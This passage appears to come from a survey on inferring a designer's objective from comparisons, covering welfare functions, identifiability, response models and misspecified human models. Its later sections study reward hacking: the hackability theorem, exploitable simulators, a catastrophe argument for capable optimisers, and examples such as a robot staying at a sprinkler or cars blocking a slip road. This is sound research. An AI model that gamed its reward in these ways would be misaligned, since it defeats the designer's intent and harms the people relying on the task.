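They also consider mistakes that are more likely in close calls. Their formula is the exponential response model with the logarithm of welfare in place of value and a parameter τ in place of β. It simplifies to

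P(choose u over v) = M(u)^τ / (M(u)^τ + M(v)^τ).

Only the ratio of the two welfare scores matters, so τ, unlike β, does not depend on the unit of utility. An official with p = −1 values (4, 1) at 1.6 and (2, 2) at 2. She would choose correctly 56% of the time at τ = 1 and 90% of the time at τ = 10. She would answer the second question in the search at random for any τ, because she values both options equally. As with the search for a classifier metric, later questions would not correct a mistake on the first.

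### The food-allocation test

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with data from a US nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food. An earlier project had used eight features, such as travel time and the local poverty rate, to estimate how 18 stakeholders valued each of the hundreds of organisations that might receive a donation. The stakeholders included donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations. Each possible recipient therefore had 18 utilities, one for each stakeholder.

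The researchers then chose p = −1.62 and random weights, and used them to generate noisy comparisons between recipients. Their algorithm tried a range of values for p and adjusted the weights separately for each. With more comparisons, the learned weights came closer to the true ones, and the learned function predicted more of the error-free choices correctly. The estimates of p varied considerably, but were more consistent when the researchers repeated the test with p = 1.62. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changes in p affect the fit less when p is negative, which agrees with the example of (4, 1).

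The stakeholders in this test were real, but the judge was a formula from the family that the method assumes. The test shows that the algorithm can recover a power mean from noisy answers, but it provides no evidence that the nonprofit's staff, or anyone else, weigh people's interests this way. The method also treated the 18 utilities as exact, although a model had estimated them.

### When the utilities are unknown

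Most committees and officials have no such estimates, and how much they need to ask people depends on the welfare function. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that each voter's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. One comparison per voter is then enough to estimate the average voter's weights and find an option that approximately maximizes utilitarian welfare. Nash welfare also depends on how much voters differ, and estimating this requires a second comparison from each voter.

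Even if voters provide only rankings, choosing p can determine a voting rule. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) assume that voters draw their utilities independently from the same distribution, which favours no option in advance. They prove that for any finite p, some scoring rule gives the highest expected welfare as the number of voters grows. At p = 1, each place in a ranking earns points equal to the average utility of the option a voter puts there. At p = 0, the points equal the average logarithm of that utility.

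With four options and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the utilitarian points are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which is Borda. The Nash points are approximately 1, 0.82, 0.55 and 0. If the committee that preferred 2-2-2 to 1-1-4 has a scoring rule in mind, that rule must give second place more than two thirds of a point, so on these assumptions its answer fits Nash welfare better than utilitarian welfare. But if voters usually find three of the options about equally good and the fourth much worse, the utilitarian rule would also give second place more than two thirds of a point. The committee's answers about rank lists therefore reveal its p only to someone who also knows how voters' utilities are spread.

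## When do comparisons determine the intended objective?

A designer could answer every question correctly without determining her objective, just as comparing rank lists does not determine the committee's welfare function. An objective is *identifiable* if answers to all the available questions would determine it, up to differences that do not matter for its intended use. If it is not identifiable, no method of choosing among those questions can determine it.

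### Cutting down the possible weights

Suppose the value of a behaviour is w·μ, where μ lists the behaviour's average features and w the designer's weights. If she prefers behaviour i to behaviour j and makes no mistakes, then w·μᵢ is greater than w·μⱼ, and so

w·(μᵢ − μⱼ) > 0.

With two features, we can draw each possible w as an arrow from the centre of a sheet of paper. The arrows that satisfy the inequality all lie on one side of a straight line through the centre. Each side is called a *half-space*, and the inequality divides the space this way for any number of features. Every answer rules out one half-space, and the weights consistent with all the answers form a cone with its tip at the centre.

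Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two features. A driver wants to save time and fuel, and time counts twice as much as fuel for her, so her weights (w₁, w₂) are (2, 1). A trip through the city scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, while a trip by motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. She values the trips at −5.6 and −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it is slower. The motorway trip minus the city trip is (−0.3, 0.8), so her choice implies that −0.3w₁ + 0.8w₂ is positive, which means time counts less than 2.67 times as much as fuel.

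The table adds two more questions for illustration. Both weights are assumed to be positive, so the arrow could at first point anywhere in a quarter circle.

| Preferred trip minus the other (time, fuel) | What her answer implies for w₁/w₂ | Width of the remaining cone |
|---|---|---|
| No question yet | Above 0 | 90° |
| (−0.3, 0.8) | Below 2.67 | 69° |
| (0.1, −0.1) | Above 1 | 24° |
| (0.1, −0.18) | Above 1.8 | 8° |

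With a fixed list of trips, the cone eventually stops narrowing, because all the weights left in it rank the trips in the same order. This does no harm as long as the agent chooses from that list. If the candidates vary continuously, as the classifiers on the boundary did, the cone can shrink towards a single line.

It cannot shrink to a single point, because only the direction of the weights matters, as it did for Alice's reward functions.

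A feature that never varies is a more serious problem. Suppose the driver also cares about how far she drives on ice, but all the questions are about trips in July. Every trip scores zero for ice, so the third entry of μᵢ − μⱼ is always zero and the weight on ice drops out of every inequality. The agent would learn nothing about that weight, however many questions she answered. The same would be true if every trip included the same distance on ice. The Lavaland robot had this problem with lava. If trips differed in time only because of ice, with each kilometre of ice adding ten minutes, her answers could determine only a combination of the weights on time and ice.

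This limit also applies when people compare items directly, without listing features. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition for the Bradley–Terry model, which is that chains of comparisons must connect all the items. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, their answers can't show whether a given poem is better than a given recipe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training language models on comparisons can produce useful policies but determines the reward only partially, and only for the kinds of options that people compared.

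### What mistakes reveal

An errorless answer shows which behaviour is better but not by how much. A designer who makes mistakes in a known way reveals more. If she answers the same question many times and picks behaviour i in a share p of them, the exponential response model gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × w·(μᵢ − μⱼ).

Suppose the driver chooses the motorway about 73% of the time and, in the question with a difference of (0.1, −0.1), the faster trip about 62% of the time. The left-hand side is then about 1 for the motorway question and 0.5 for the other. Solving these two equations for the two unknowns gives βw = (10, 5), so time counts twice as much as fuel. When she answered the same two questions without errors, the ratio could be anything from 1 to 2.67.

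The solution determines the product βw, but not β and w separately. The driver might have weights of (2, 1) and a β of 5, or weights of (10, 5) and a β of 1. A careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones give the same answers. This doesn't matter for the driver's own trips, but it would matter when adding up the preferences of several drivers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in a model where each answer from a chatbot has an average reward and a spread around it. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number changes no choice probability. The paper fixes the scale by collecting extra data on how likely each answer is to exceed two fixed thresholds.

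All of this depends on knowing the response model. If we know only that the driver picks the better trip more than half the time, we can infer from the 73% that the motorway is better, but not by how much. If we also know that larger gaps produce higher percentages, we can rank the gaps but still can't measure them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) stresses that many kinds of error do not reveal the sizes of the gaps as the exponential model does.

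The reliability of answers may also vary between questions. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may split evenly between two options because the options are about equally good, or because one is much better but the difference is hard to notice, as when the other is fluent but contains a subtle error. Their choices determine only the product of the difference in quality and the attention they paid to it.

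This can do harm. For example, suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and people compare each pair 100 times. A's advantage over C is large but hard to see.

| Pair | Wins for the better option | Wins for the other |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55 | 45 |
| B and C | 73 | 27 |
| A and C | 55 | 45 |

The better option wins every pairing. But when all pairs have the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by total wins, so it wrongly puts B, with 118 wins, ahead of A, with 110. Xing proves that such errors can remain no matter how much data we collect.

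We can test for this problem. If one reward explains all the choices, the log-odds of A against B and of B against C must add up to the log-odds of A against C. Here they add up to about 1.2, so A should beat C 77% of the time, not 55%. Xing applied a test of this kind to votes on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two language models, and found a larger mismatch than chance would explain. Possible causes include uneven attention and disagreement among the voters. Data that pass the test can still mislead. If people favour a familiar format by the same amount in every comparison, their choices will be consistent, but the learned reward will include that preference.

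### Reward functions that comparisons cannot separate

So far, only a few weights have been unknown. Skalse and colleagues study the general case, where a reward function can give any number to each step an agent takes, depending on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. They ask which reward functions would produce exactly the same data, and whether the ambiguity between them is harmless, meaning that they would all lead to the same result in the intended use.

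Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel. One reward function gives 10 points for delivery. Another gives 4 points for picking up the parcel and 6 for delivering it, and subtracts 4 if the robot puts the parcel down elsewhere or ends the run still holding it. If later rewards aren't discounted, every complete run gets the same total from both functions, so comparing complete runs can't distinguish between them.

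This is an example of *potential shaping*. We give each situation s a number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to the next step. In the example, γ is 1 and Φ is 4 while the robot holds the parcel and 0 otherwise. Over a complete run, the additions cancel except for the value of Φ at the start. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete runs, under the exponential model with a known β, leave only two things open. One is potential shaping that gives all starting situations the same Φ, which never changes which policy is best. The other is the reward for steps that the agent cannot reach, which includes any hazard that is absent from the training environment.

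Comparing fragments of runs removes the ambiguity about shaping. A designer could say whether picking up the parcel is better than doing nothing, and only one of the two functions rewards the pickup. This works only if she judges the pickup by its immediate reward, not by the delivery it makes possible.

If the designer never errs, her comparisons reveal only her ranking, which may not be enough to determine her objective when outcomes depend on chance. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). A safe action earns nothing, and a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, and worse if it is worth 9. In both cases the designer prefers winning to earning nothing, and earning nothing to losing, so her ranking of outcomes doesn't show which action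 she would want.

In principle, the frequency of her mistakes would help here. With β at 0.1, she would choose nothing over losing in 73% of her answers, and winning over nothing in 75% if the win is worth 11 or 71% if it is worth 9. Distinguishing 75% from 73% would take several thousand answers to each question. It is much easier to ask whether she prefers the risky action or the safe one. Skalse and colleagues show that such choices between gambles determine the reward function up to scale, shaping and unreachable steps, provided the designer can compare any two gambles over complete runs. A designer who compares candidate objectives by their average behaviour is also choosing between gambles, but only between those the environment offers.

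That restriction matters when the environment changes. In the training environment, the risky action wins and loses equally often, so comparing policies reveals only the sum of the two rewards. Rewards of 11 for winning and −10 for losing have the same sum as rewards of 1 and 0. Both pairs make the risky action worth 0.5 on average, and an agent that learned either would act correctly. If the chance of winning fell to 10%, the risky action would be worth −7.9 under the first pair and 0.1 under the second, so an agent that had learned the second pair would still take it.

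Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind. If data depend only on each action's average reward in the original environment, they don't constrain any action's average reward in a new environment where its results have different probabilities. They conclude that such data can't guarantee good behaviour even after a small change of environment. Their proof doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, and not on where the action leads.

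Combining different kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity. If the designer also says that losing is worse than nothing, she rules out rewards of 1 and 0, though not 1.1 and −0.1. Asking her about environments with other odds would be more informative. If the rewards are 11 and −10, she should be indifferent when the chance of winning is about 48%. Finding that point gives the ratio of the two rewards.

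### Preferences or mistakes?

These results assume that we know how the designer's choices depend on her objective. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews work by economists, from the 1990s onwards, on what happens when we know less. This work shows that choices alone do not determine a person's rewards, patience and beliefs together. For example, someone who turns down a gamble may hate losing, or may think she is likely to lose.

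Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the problem to irrational agents. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward function.

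Alice paid $2 more for a daytime flight. She may dislike night flights and choose the option she likes more, like night flights and always choose the option she likes less, or have no preferences and book daytime flights out of habit. Watching her choose from more lists doesn't help, because we can extend each explanation to every list. Asking her what she wants doesn't settle it either, because her answers are behaviour too. The exponential model has the same problem, since reversing the signs of both β and w leaves every choice probability unchanged. Methods that require β to be positive exclude the reversed explanation by assumption.

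Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't exclude the strange explanations for being complicated, because they are among the simplest if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, and "she wants nothing and always does this" adds almost nothing to a description of that behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect for wine. The reversed explanation only adds two minus signs to the realistic one, so it is about as short.

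The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture with mostly qualitative support, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss and also the most dangerous, because an agent that acted on it would do the opposite of what Alice wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs *normative assumptions* about what people want and what counts as reasonable, and that observation can't supply these assumptions. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about each other's mistakes.

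The assumptions can be modest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes that a person uses the same planner for every task. This rules out explanations in which her way of choosing changes arbitrarily between tasks, and lets a method learn her biases from what the tasks have in common. It doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which requires a further assumption. It would be enough to assume that she does better than chance by her own objective, which few people would dispute for a designer answering simple questions.

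We can learn more about what someone wants if we assume more about how she chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If we assume only that her average loss per choice shrinks to zero, we can learn which option is best for her but not how much better it is. If we assume that her choices come to follow the exponential model with a known β, we can also learn the values of the options, once we fix their total.

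A slightly wrong model of a person's behaviour can do a lot of harm or only a little. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model is worth the effort. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly assuming people are rational can lead to worse estimates than ignoring their behaviour altogether. With a correct model of the bias, biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour, for example when a person's mistakes reveal how strong her preferences are.

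### Summed reward or regret?

Even a careful designer may judge behaviour by something other than the rewards it collects. In a *segment*, a short excerpt from a run, most methods assume that she adds up the rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that she judges by how far the segment falls short of the best available behaviour, which they call its *regret*. If nothing depends on chance,

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the segment + V(end)),

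where V is the most that the agent could still collect from a given situation.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent starts four steps from its goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so someone who sums rewards would be indifferent. The first segment ends two steps from the goal, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The second ends six steps from the goal, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. Most people would surely prefer the first.

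If people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of segments always determine which policies are best, whether or not people make mistakes. Optimal behaviour has zero regret, so it ranks highest. In the gambling example, if winning were worth 11, the designer would prefer the risky action to the safe one, even in a run where the risky action lost.

Comparisons based on summed reward may not determine the intended objective. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes a reward of -1 per step to +1. This doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but an agent that receives +1 per step will avoid the goal for as long as it can. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments.

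The advantage of regret depends on the assumption that the designer can recognise optimal behaviour, so her answers partly reveal a plan that she has already worked out. The guarantee also covers only the environment in which she gave those answers.

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people's preferences better by asking online workers to compare segments of a delivery van's route on a 10-by-10 grid, after teaching them what each event was worth in dollars. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing scores 0.69). The regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, and the summed-reward model gave 54%, so both left most of the variation unexplained. The difference was larger in the behaviour learned using each model.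 The summed-reward method produced policies worse than moving at random when it was trained without the data that the researchers had collected solely to help it.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a method that assumes people judge by summed reward when they actually judge by regret. The method then learns how much worse each action is than the best one, and treats that as the reward. In a deterministic environment, this learned reward is the intended reward plus potential shaping, with the optimal value function V as the potential, so the best policy stays the same as long as the method does not also add a constant. But V depends on the environment, so if the same action later leads somewhere else, the learned reward will still reflect which actions were best before the change.

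One solution is to compare complete runs from the same start, because the two models agree on these comparisons when the environment is deterministic. Another approach, used in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), is to try to get people to judge the way the method assumes.

### Conditions that are sufficient

If the intended objective is a weighted sum of features, comparisons determine its weights up to scale when all four of these conditions hold:

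1. The intended objective belongs to the assumed family. The designer's answers can refute this, if no set of weights fits them and mistakes are an unlikely explanation. They can't confirm it, because a missing feature may not have varied among the candidates. (The next section covers what happens when the family leaves out the intended objective.)
2. The candidates vary enough. With a known response model and β above zero, this means as many linearly independent differences μᵢ − μⱼ as there are features. If the designer never errs, the candidates must also include close calls for every trade-off. We can check the differences before asking anything, but only for the features on the list and the environments at hand.
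3. The response model is right, including what she judges by and how her reliability varies. Repeating questions, adding up log-odds around a cycle and predicting answers that the method has not used can all expose a wrong model. None of them can exclude the reversed explanation, or a bias that favours an option equally in every comparison.
4. The designer applies one standard throughout. Asking early questions again at the end can show that her standard has changed, though chance errors can look similar. It won't reveal a standard that is wrong but consistent, such as that of a driver who answers every question as if she were paying for the fuel when her employer is.

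## What if every candidate is far from the intended objective?

Even if every candidate is far from the intended objective, the agent can find that objective as long as its own hypotheses include it. If they don't, no answer can lead the agent to it, and the agent may become sure of a wrong one.

Mindermann and colleagues simulated both situations using linear candidates and a quadratic intended objective, which had weights on hundreds of combinations of features. The agent recovered the objective well when its hypotheses were also quadratic. When its hypotheses were linear, it became confident but had high regret. The kind of question was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the hypotheses.

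### Confidence in the wrong objective

The following example shows how an agent can become both confident and wrong. Suppose Alice doesn't mind flying at night but would pay $12 to avoid changing planes at night. The agent assumes that she has a single overnight penalty for all flights, and at first it considers every penalty equally likely. It asks her two questions, ten times each:

- Two reward functions lead to flights with one stop, a $6 overnight flight and a $12 daytime flight. She picks the daytime flight every time.
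- Two others lead to nonstop flights, a $7 overnight flight and a $13 daytime flight. She picks the overnight flight every time.

With β at 1, the penalty that best fits these 20 answers is $6, and the posterior's standard deviation is only about 45 cents. But $6 isn't Alice's actual penalty for any flight. The agent will pay $5 extra for a nonstop daytime flight, which is worth nothing extra to her. It will also book an overnight connection to save $7, which leaves her $5 worse off. Asking the same questions again would make the agent more confident in the $6 estimate without correcting it.

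The agent could notice the problem by checking its predictions against her answers. If the penalty were $6, both questions would be toss-ups, and the chance of these 20 answers would be about one in a million. But if every overnight flight on the list had a stop, a penalty of $12 would fit all her answers, and the check would not reveal the problem. Adding a separate penalty for overnight connections would let the agent represent what she wants, although it would have more weights to learn.

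Combining evidence from two sources can cause the same problem. Suppose Alice's past bookings suggest an overnight penalty of $0, a reward function she wrote suggests $12, and each estimate has a standard deviation of $1. Multiplying the likelihoods, the usual way to combine them, gives $6 with a standard deviation of 71 cents. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that when two sources conflict like this, the agent's model of at least one is probably wrong, so the agent should retreat to a broader distribution over reward functions.

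In Alice's case, it could give each estimate a probability of one half. The average penalty would still be $6, so an agent that maximises expected reward would buy the same flights at first. The benefit comes with the next answer. If Alice now pays $6 more for a daytime flight, the average under the broad distribution rises from $6 to nearly $12, while the multiplied estimate rises by only about 22 cents.

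Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design*, and a variant of it. Every method they compared traded off caution against informativeness, and they judge that these two strike a good balance. Their experiments used only a toy environment. The approach protects against one bad source if the other is good. If both sources are wrong in the same way, they agree, so nothing prompts the agent to be cautious.

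### What did she choose from?

An agent can have the right hypotheses and still misread an answer because it is wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies cases where a person picks from one set of options and the robot assumes she picked from another. The table illustrates this with the earlier hypotheses (an overnight penalty of $0 or $3, equally likely, with β = 1). The $9 flight is nonstop and during the day.

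| Flights Alice saw | Flights the agent thinks she saw | Her choice | Correct probability of $3 penalty | Agent's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6, $7 | $6, $7, $9 | $7 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| $6, $8 | $6, $7, $8 | $8 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| $6, $7, $9 | $7, $9 | $9 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the agent wrongly assumes Alice saw and turned down a daytime flight that cost only $2 more, so it concludes that she probably doesn't mind night flights. In the second row, the agent draws the right conclusion but is too confident in it. In the third row, its mistake is harmless because the $6 flight was never a serious option.

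*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* also found that the harm varies with the kind of mismatch between the options the robot assumes and those the person considered. Some kinds were especially harmful, while under certain conditions the expected regret was zero. The paper suggests choosing the robot's assumed set so that a mismatch does little damage, and having the robot check with the person when her answer looks implausible. It mostly drew the sets at random, but people may overlook options less randomly.

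Explicit queries avoid much of this problem because the system has a record of which candidates it showed. A designer who writes her own reward function chooses from the functions that occurred to her, and the agent has to infer what they were.

### When the preferred candidate becomes the worse one

A correctly interpreted answer can still lead to a bad decision if someone uses the winning candidate as an objective. Suppose an agent can choose among three plans, and a designer compares candidates A and B by the plans they lead to.

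| Plan | Intended value | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| p2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| p3 | −10 | 9 | 4 |

At first, the agent's search finds only p1 and p2. Optimising A gives p1, worth 5, and optimising B gives p2, worth 4, so the designer prefers A. Later, a more capable agent also finds p3. Optimising A now gives p3, worth −10, while optimising B still gives p2.

The designer's ranking of p1 above p2 is still correct. The mistake is to read it as ranking A above B. The tournament between Gran Turismo agents ranks reward functions this way, so its winner could become a poor choice if someone trained a stronger agent on it. Inverse reward design uses the designer's answer only as evidence about p1 and p2. If p3 involves something that neither plan does, the value of p3 remains uncertain, and a cautious planner like the Lavaland robot's would tend to avoid p3.

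Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such reversals are impossible. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions strictly rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher score on one never lowers the score on the other.

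If the set contains only p1 and p2, candidate A is unhackable with respect to the intended objective, but adding p3 makes it hackable. Candidate B is hackable in both cases because it ranks p2 above p1. Yet the designer loses at most 1 point with B and can lose 15 with A. The definition covers only whether a reversal is possible, not how much harm it would do.

Leaving things out of a reward function is sometimes safe. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Treating unequal things as equal is also sometimes safe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. But if the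 kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot must clean a room either every day or never. If it can clean a room on some days and skip it on others, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom ranks cleaning the attic every other day above cleaning the kitchen every day, a ranking the owner disagrees with.

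### The hackability theorem

This is an instance of a general result from Skalse and colleagues, which applies to environments with finitely many situations, all of them reachable, and at least two actions. Suppose the set of policies contains an *open set*, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. Then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

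The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum of its *visit counts*, which measure how often it takes each action in each situation (later visits count for less if there is discounting). The weights are the rewards. If we ignore differences between reward functions that affect no comparison, two functions that rank policies differently point in different directions. Some small change in the visit counts then raises one value and lowers the other, and an open set always contains a policy that makes this change. Limiting the set to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't prevent this.

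Skalse and colleagues show that when the set of policies is finite, for any reward function there is another that is unhackable with respect to it, ranks the policies differently and doesn't value them all equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, omitted from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, every reward function that isn't constant either rises or falls steadily, so any two of them give the same order or exactly opposite orders.

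A candidate that correctly ranks the few policies a designer compares may therefore still misrank others that an agent might learn. But the theorem doesn't show that training will find a harmful reversal. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave approximate or probabilistic versions to future work. Experiments by Pan and colleagues, which Skalse and colleagues cite, provide some evidence on how often the harm occurs. Optimising flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues built by hand led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

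A faulty simulator can also cause reversals, even with a perfect reward function. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model of the environment *exploitable* if it ranks two policies one way and the real environment ranks them the other way. Exploitability is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and for finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy don't guarantee an unexploitable model. However, the paper derives a planning horizon short enough to keep such errors within a chosen tolerance. A designer who compares candidates by their simulated behaviour relies on the simulator as well as her own judgment.

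### How much information does a safe objective need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) makes a stronger claim about *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by optimising almost any fixed objective of this kind, unless the designer has supplied an enormous amount of information about what she wants.

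The argument compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot with random, untrained behaviour will probably fall over and do no harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function will do everything it can to bring about some arbitrary state of the world, which would probably be terrible for people. The paper defines catastrophe as performance below a safety threshold that lies between these two levels. The theorem states that an agent can reach the threshold only if

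bits of information in the proxy ≥ (1/a) × D(s, m),

where D(s, m) = s × log₂(s/m) + (1 − s) × log₂((1 − s)/(1 − m)).

Here s is the safety threshold. The number m is the average value that a capable agent achieves with the best reward function chosen without any knowledge of the designer's wishes, plus half a standard deviation. The number a is the highest chance, for any particular outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. A small a makes the requirement large because any one safe outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify roughly 1/a of them.

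As an illustration, if s is 0.5, m is 0.001 and a is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A choice between two candidates supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need to answer at least 4 million questions. The paper's own example is a software agent whose outcomes are long records of future events. The paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of them.

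The theorem's relevance depends mainly on whether the designer's preferences follow a pattern. It assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other's, so learning one value teaches the agent nothing about the rest. Alice's objective breaks this assumption because three weights determine the value of every flight. A designer with 20 known features could specify all the weights in 200 bits, using 10 bits for each. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, and the paper argues that the requirement remains huge if outcomes in the same group are also attainable in the same circumstances. It leaves other patterns to future work. The argument is therefore strongest for objectives that no short list of features captures, and it has little bearing on a designer who has such a list.

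The paper's remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimises. It starts from a harmless *base policy* and chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the base policy),

where λ measures optimisation pressure. The paper proves that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the base policy if λ is suitable, provided that some of the equally good base policies turn out better than others. The three plans show the effect. Suppose the base policy follows p3 once in 10,000 runs and otherwise chooses evenly between p1 and p2.

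| λ | Chance of p3 when optimising A | Intended value with A | Intended value with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 4.72 | 4.27 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.74 | 4.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −0.55 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −9.55 | 4.00 |

A is better than B up to a pressure of 1 and far worse at 2. A designer who compared the two at low pressure would need to know that the deployed agent will be under similar pressure. Limiting pressure also relies on the base policy being safe, and it gives up some of what a capable agent could achieve. The paper suggests an alternative, which is to keep learning the designer's preferences while the agent acts, but its theorems don't cover this case.

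### Repairing a proxy

*Preference-based reward repair*, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, follows this approach during training. It keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the system trains an agent on the corrected reward, asks the designer to compare the agent's trajectories with those of a *reference policy* (such as existing practice or a simple set of rules), and then updates the correction.

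Suppose the proxy is A and the reference policy follows p2. An agent trained on A follows p3, and the designer prefers p2. The correction could rank p2 above p3 by raising p2's score above 9 or by lowering p3's score below 3. Raising p2's score would lead the agent to follow p2 and never try p1, the best plan, while lowering p3's score would move the agent to p1. The method favours lowering the rejected trajectory's score because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high. It also discourages corrections to trajectories that the proxy already ranked correctly, and relaxes both tendencies as it collects more answers.

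This can leave a better plan undiscovered. If a fourth plan were worth 8 to the designer but scored only 2 on A, the agent would stay with p1. The designer would prefer p1 to the reference, and the proxy would also rank p1 higher, so nothing would prompt a further correction.

The method's main guarantee is only that the agent's policy, once it stops changing between rounds, is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the designer makes no mistakes, judges trajectories by regret and compares every possible pair, and that the corrected reward fits all her answers. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the corrected reward is then unhackable relative to a set of just two policies, the agent's and the reference.

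The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Result of optimising it | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when few people are infected | 6,241 |
| Insulin doses | Puts financial cost before health | Cheap treatment that harms the patient | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Self-driving cars block the slip road so that others can't join | 361 |
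| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes as watered when the robot visits a sprinkler | The robot stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

After two rounds, repair did substantially better than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best alternative on the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward function from scratch and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. In a follow-up with nine runs per method, repair was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on all tasks except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than repair once the questions had begun.

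The tomato task shows why starting from scratch can fail even with many comparisons. After 1,800 of them, the learned reward function rewarded the robot for entering a square with tomatoes, because trajectories that visited more of these squares had always won their comparisons. The robot then kept returning to the same square, although only the first visit waters a tomato.

Repair worked about as well with a random reference policy as with a sensible one, so the reference mainly has to behave differently from the agent. But a guarantee of doing at least as well as random behaviour is of little use. The proxy matters more. When a random reward function replaced the proxy in the tomato task, the method didn't recover good behaviour. The method therefore relies on the designer's first attempt, however flawed, containing real information about what she wants.

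A formula generated all the preferences, and no designer would answer 6,241 questions in a round. Slightly noisier answers made no difference in the tomato task, but doubling the noise lowered performance. At that level, a judge who would have been right about a pair 90% of the time is right 75% of the time.

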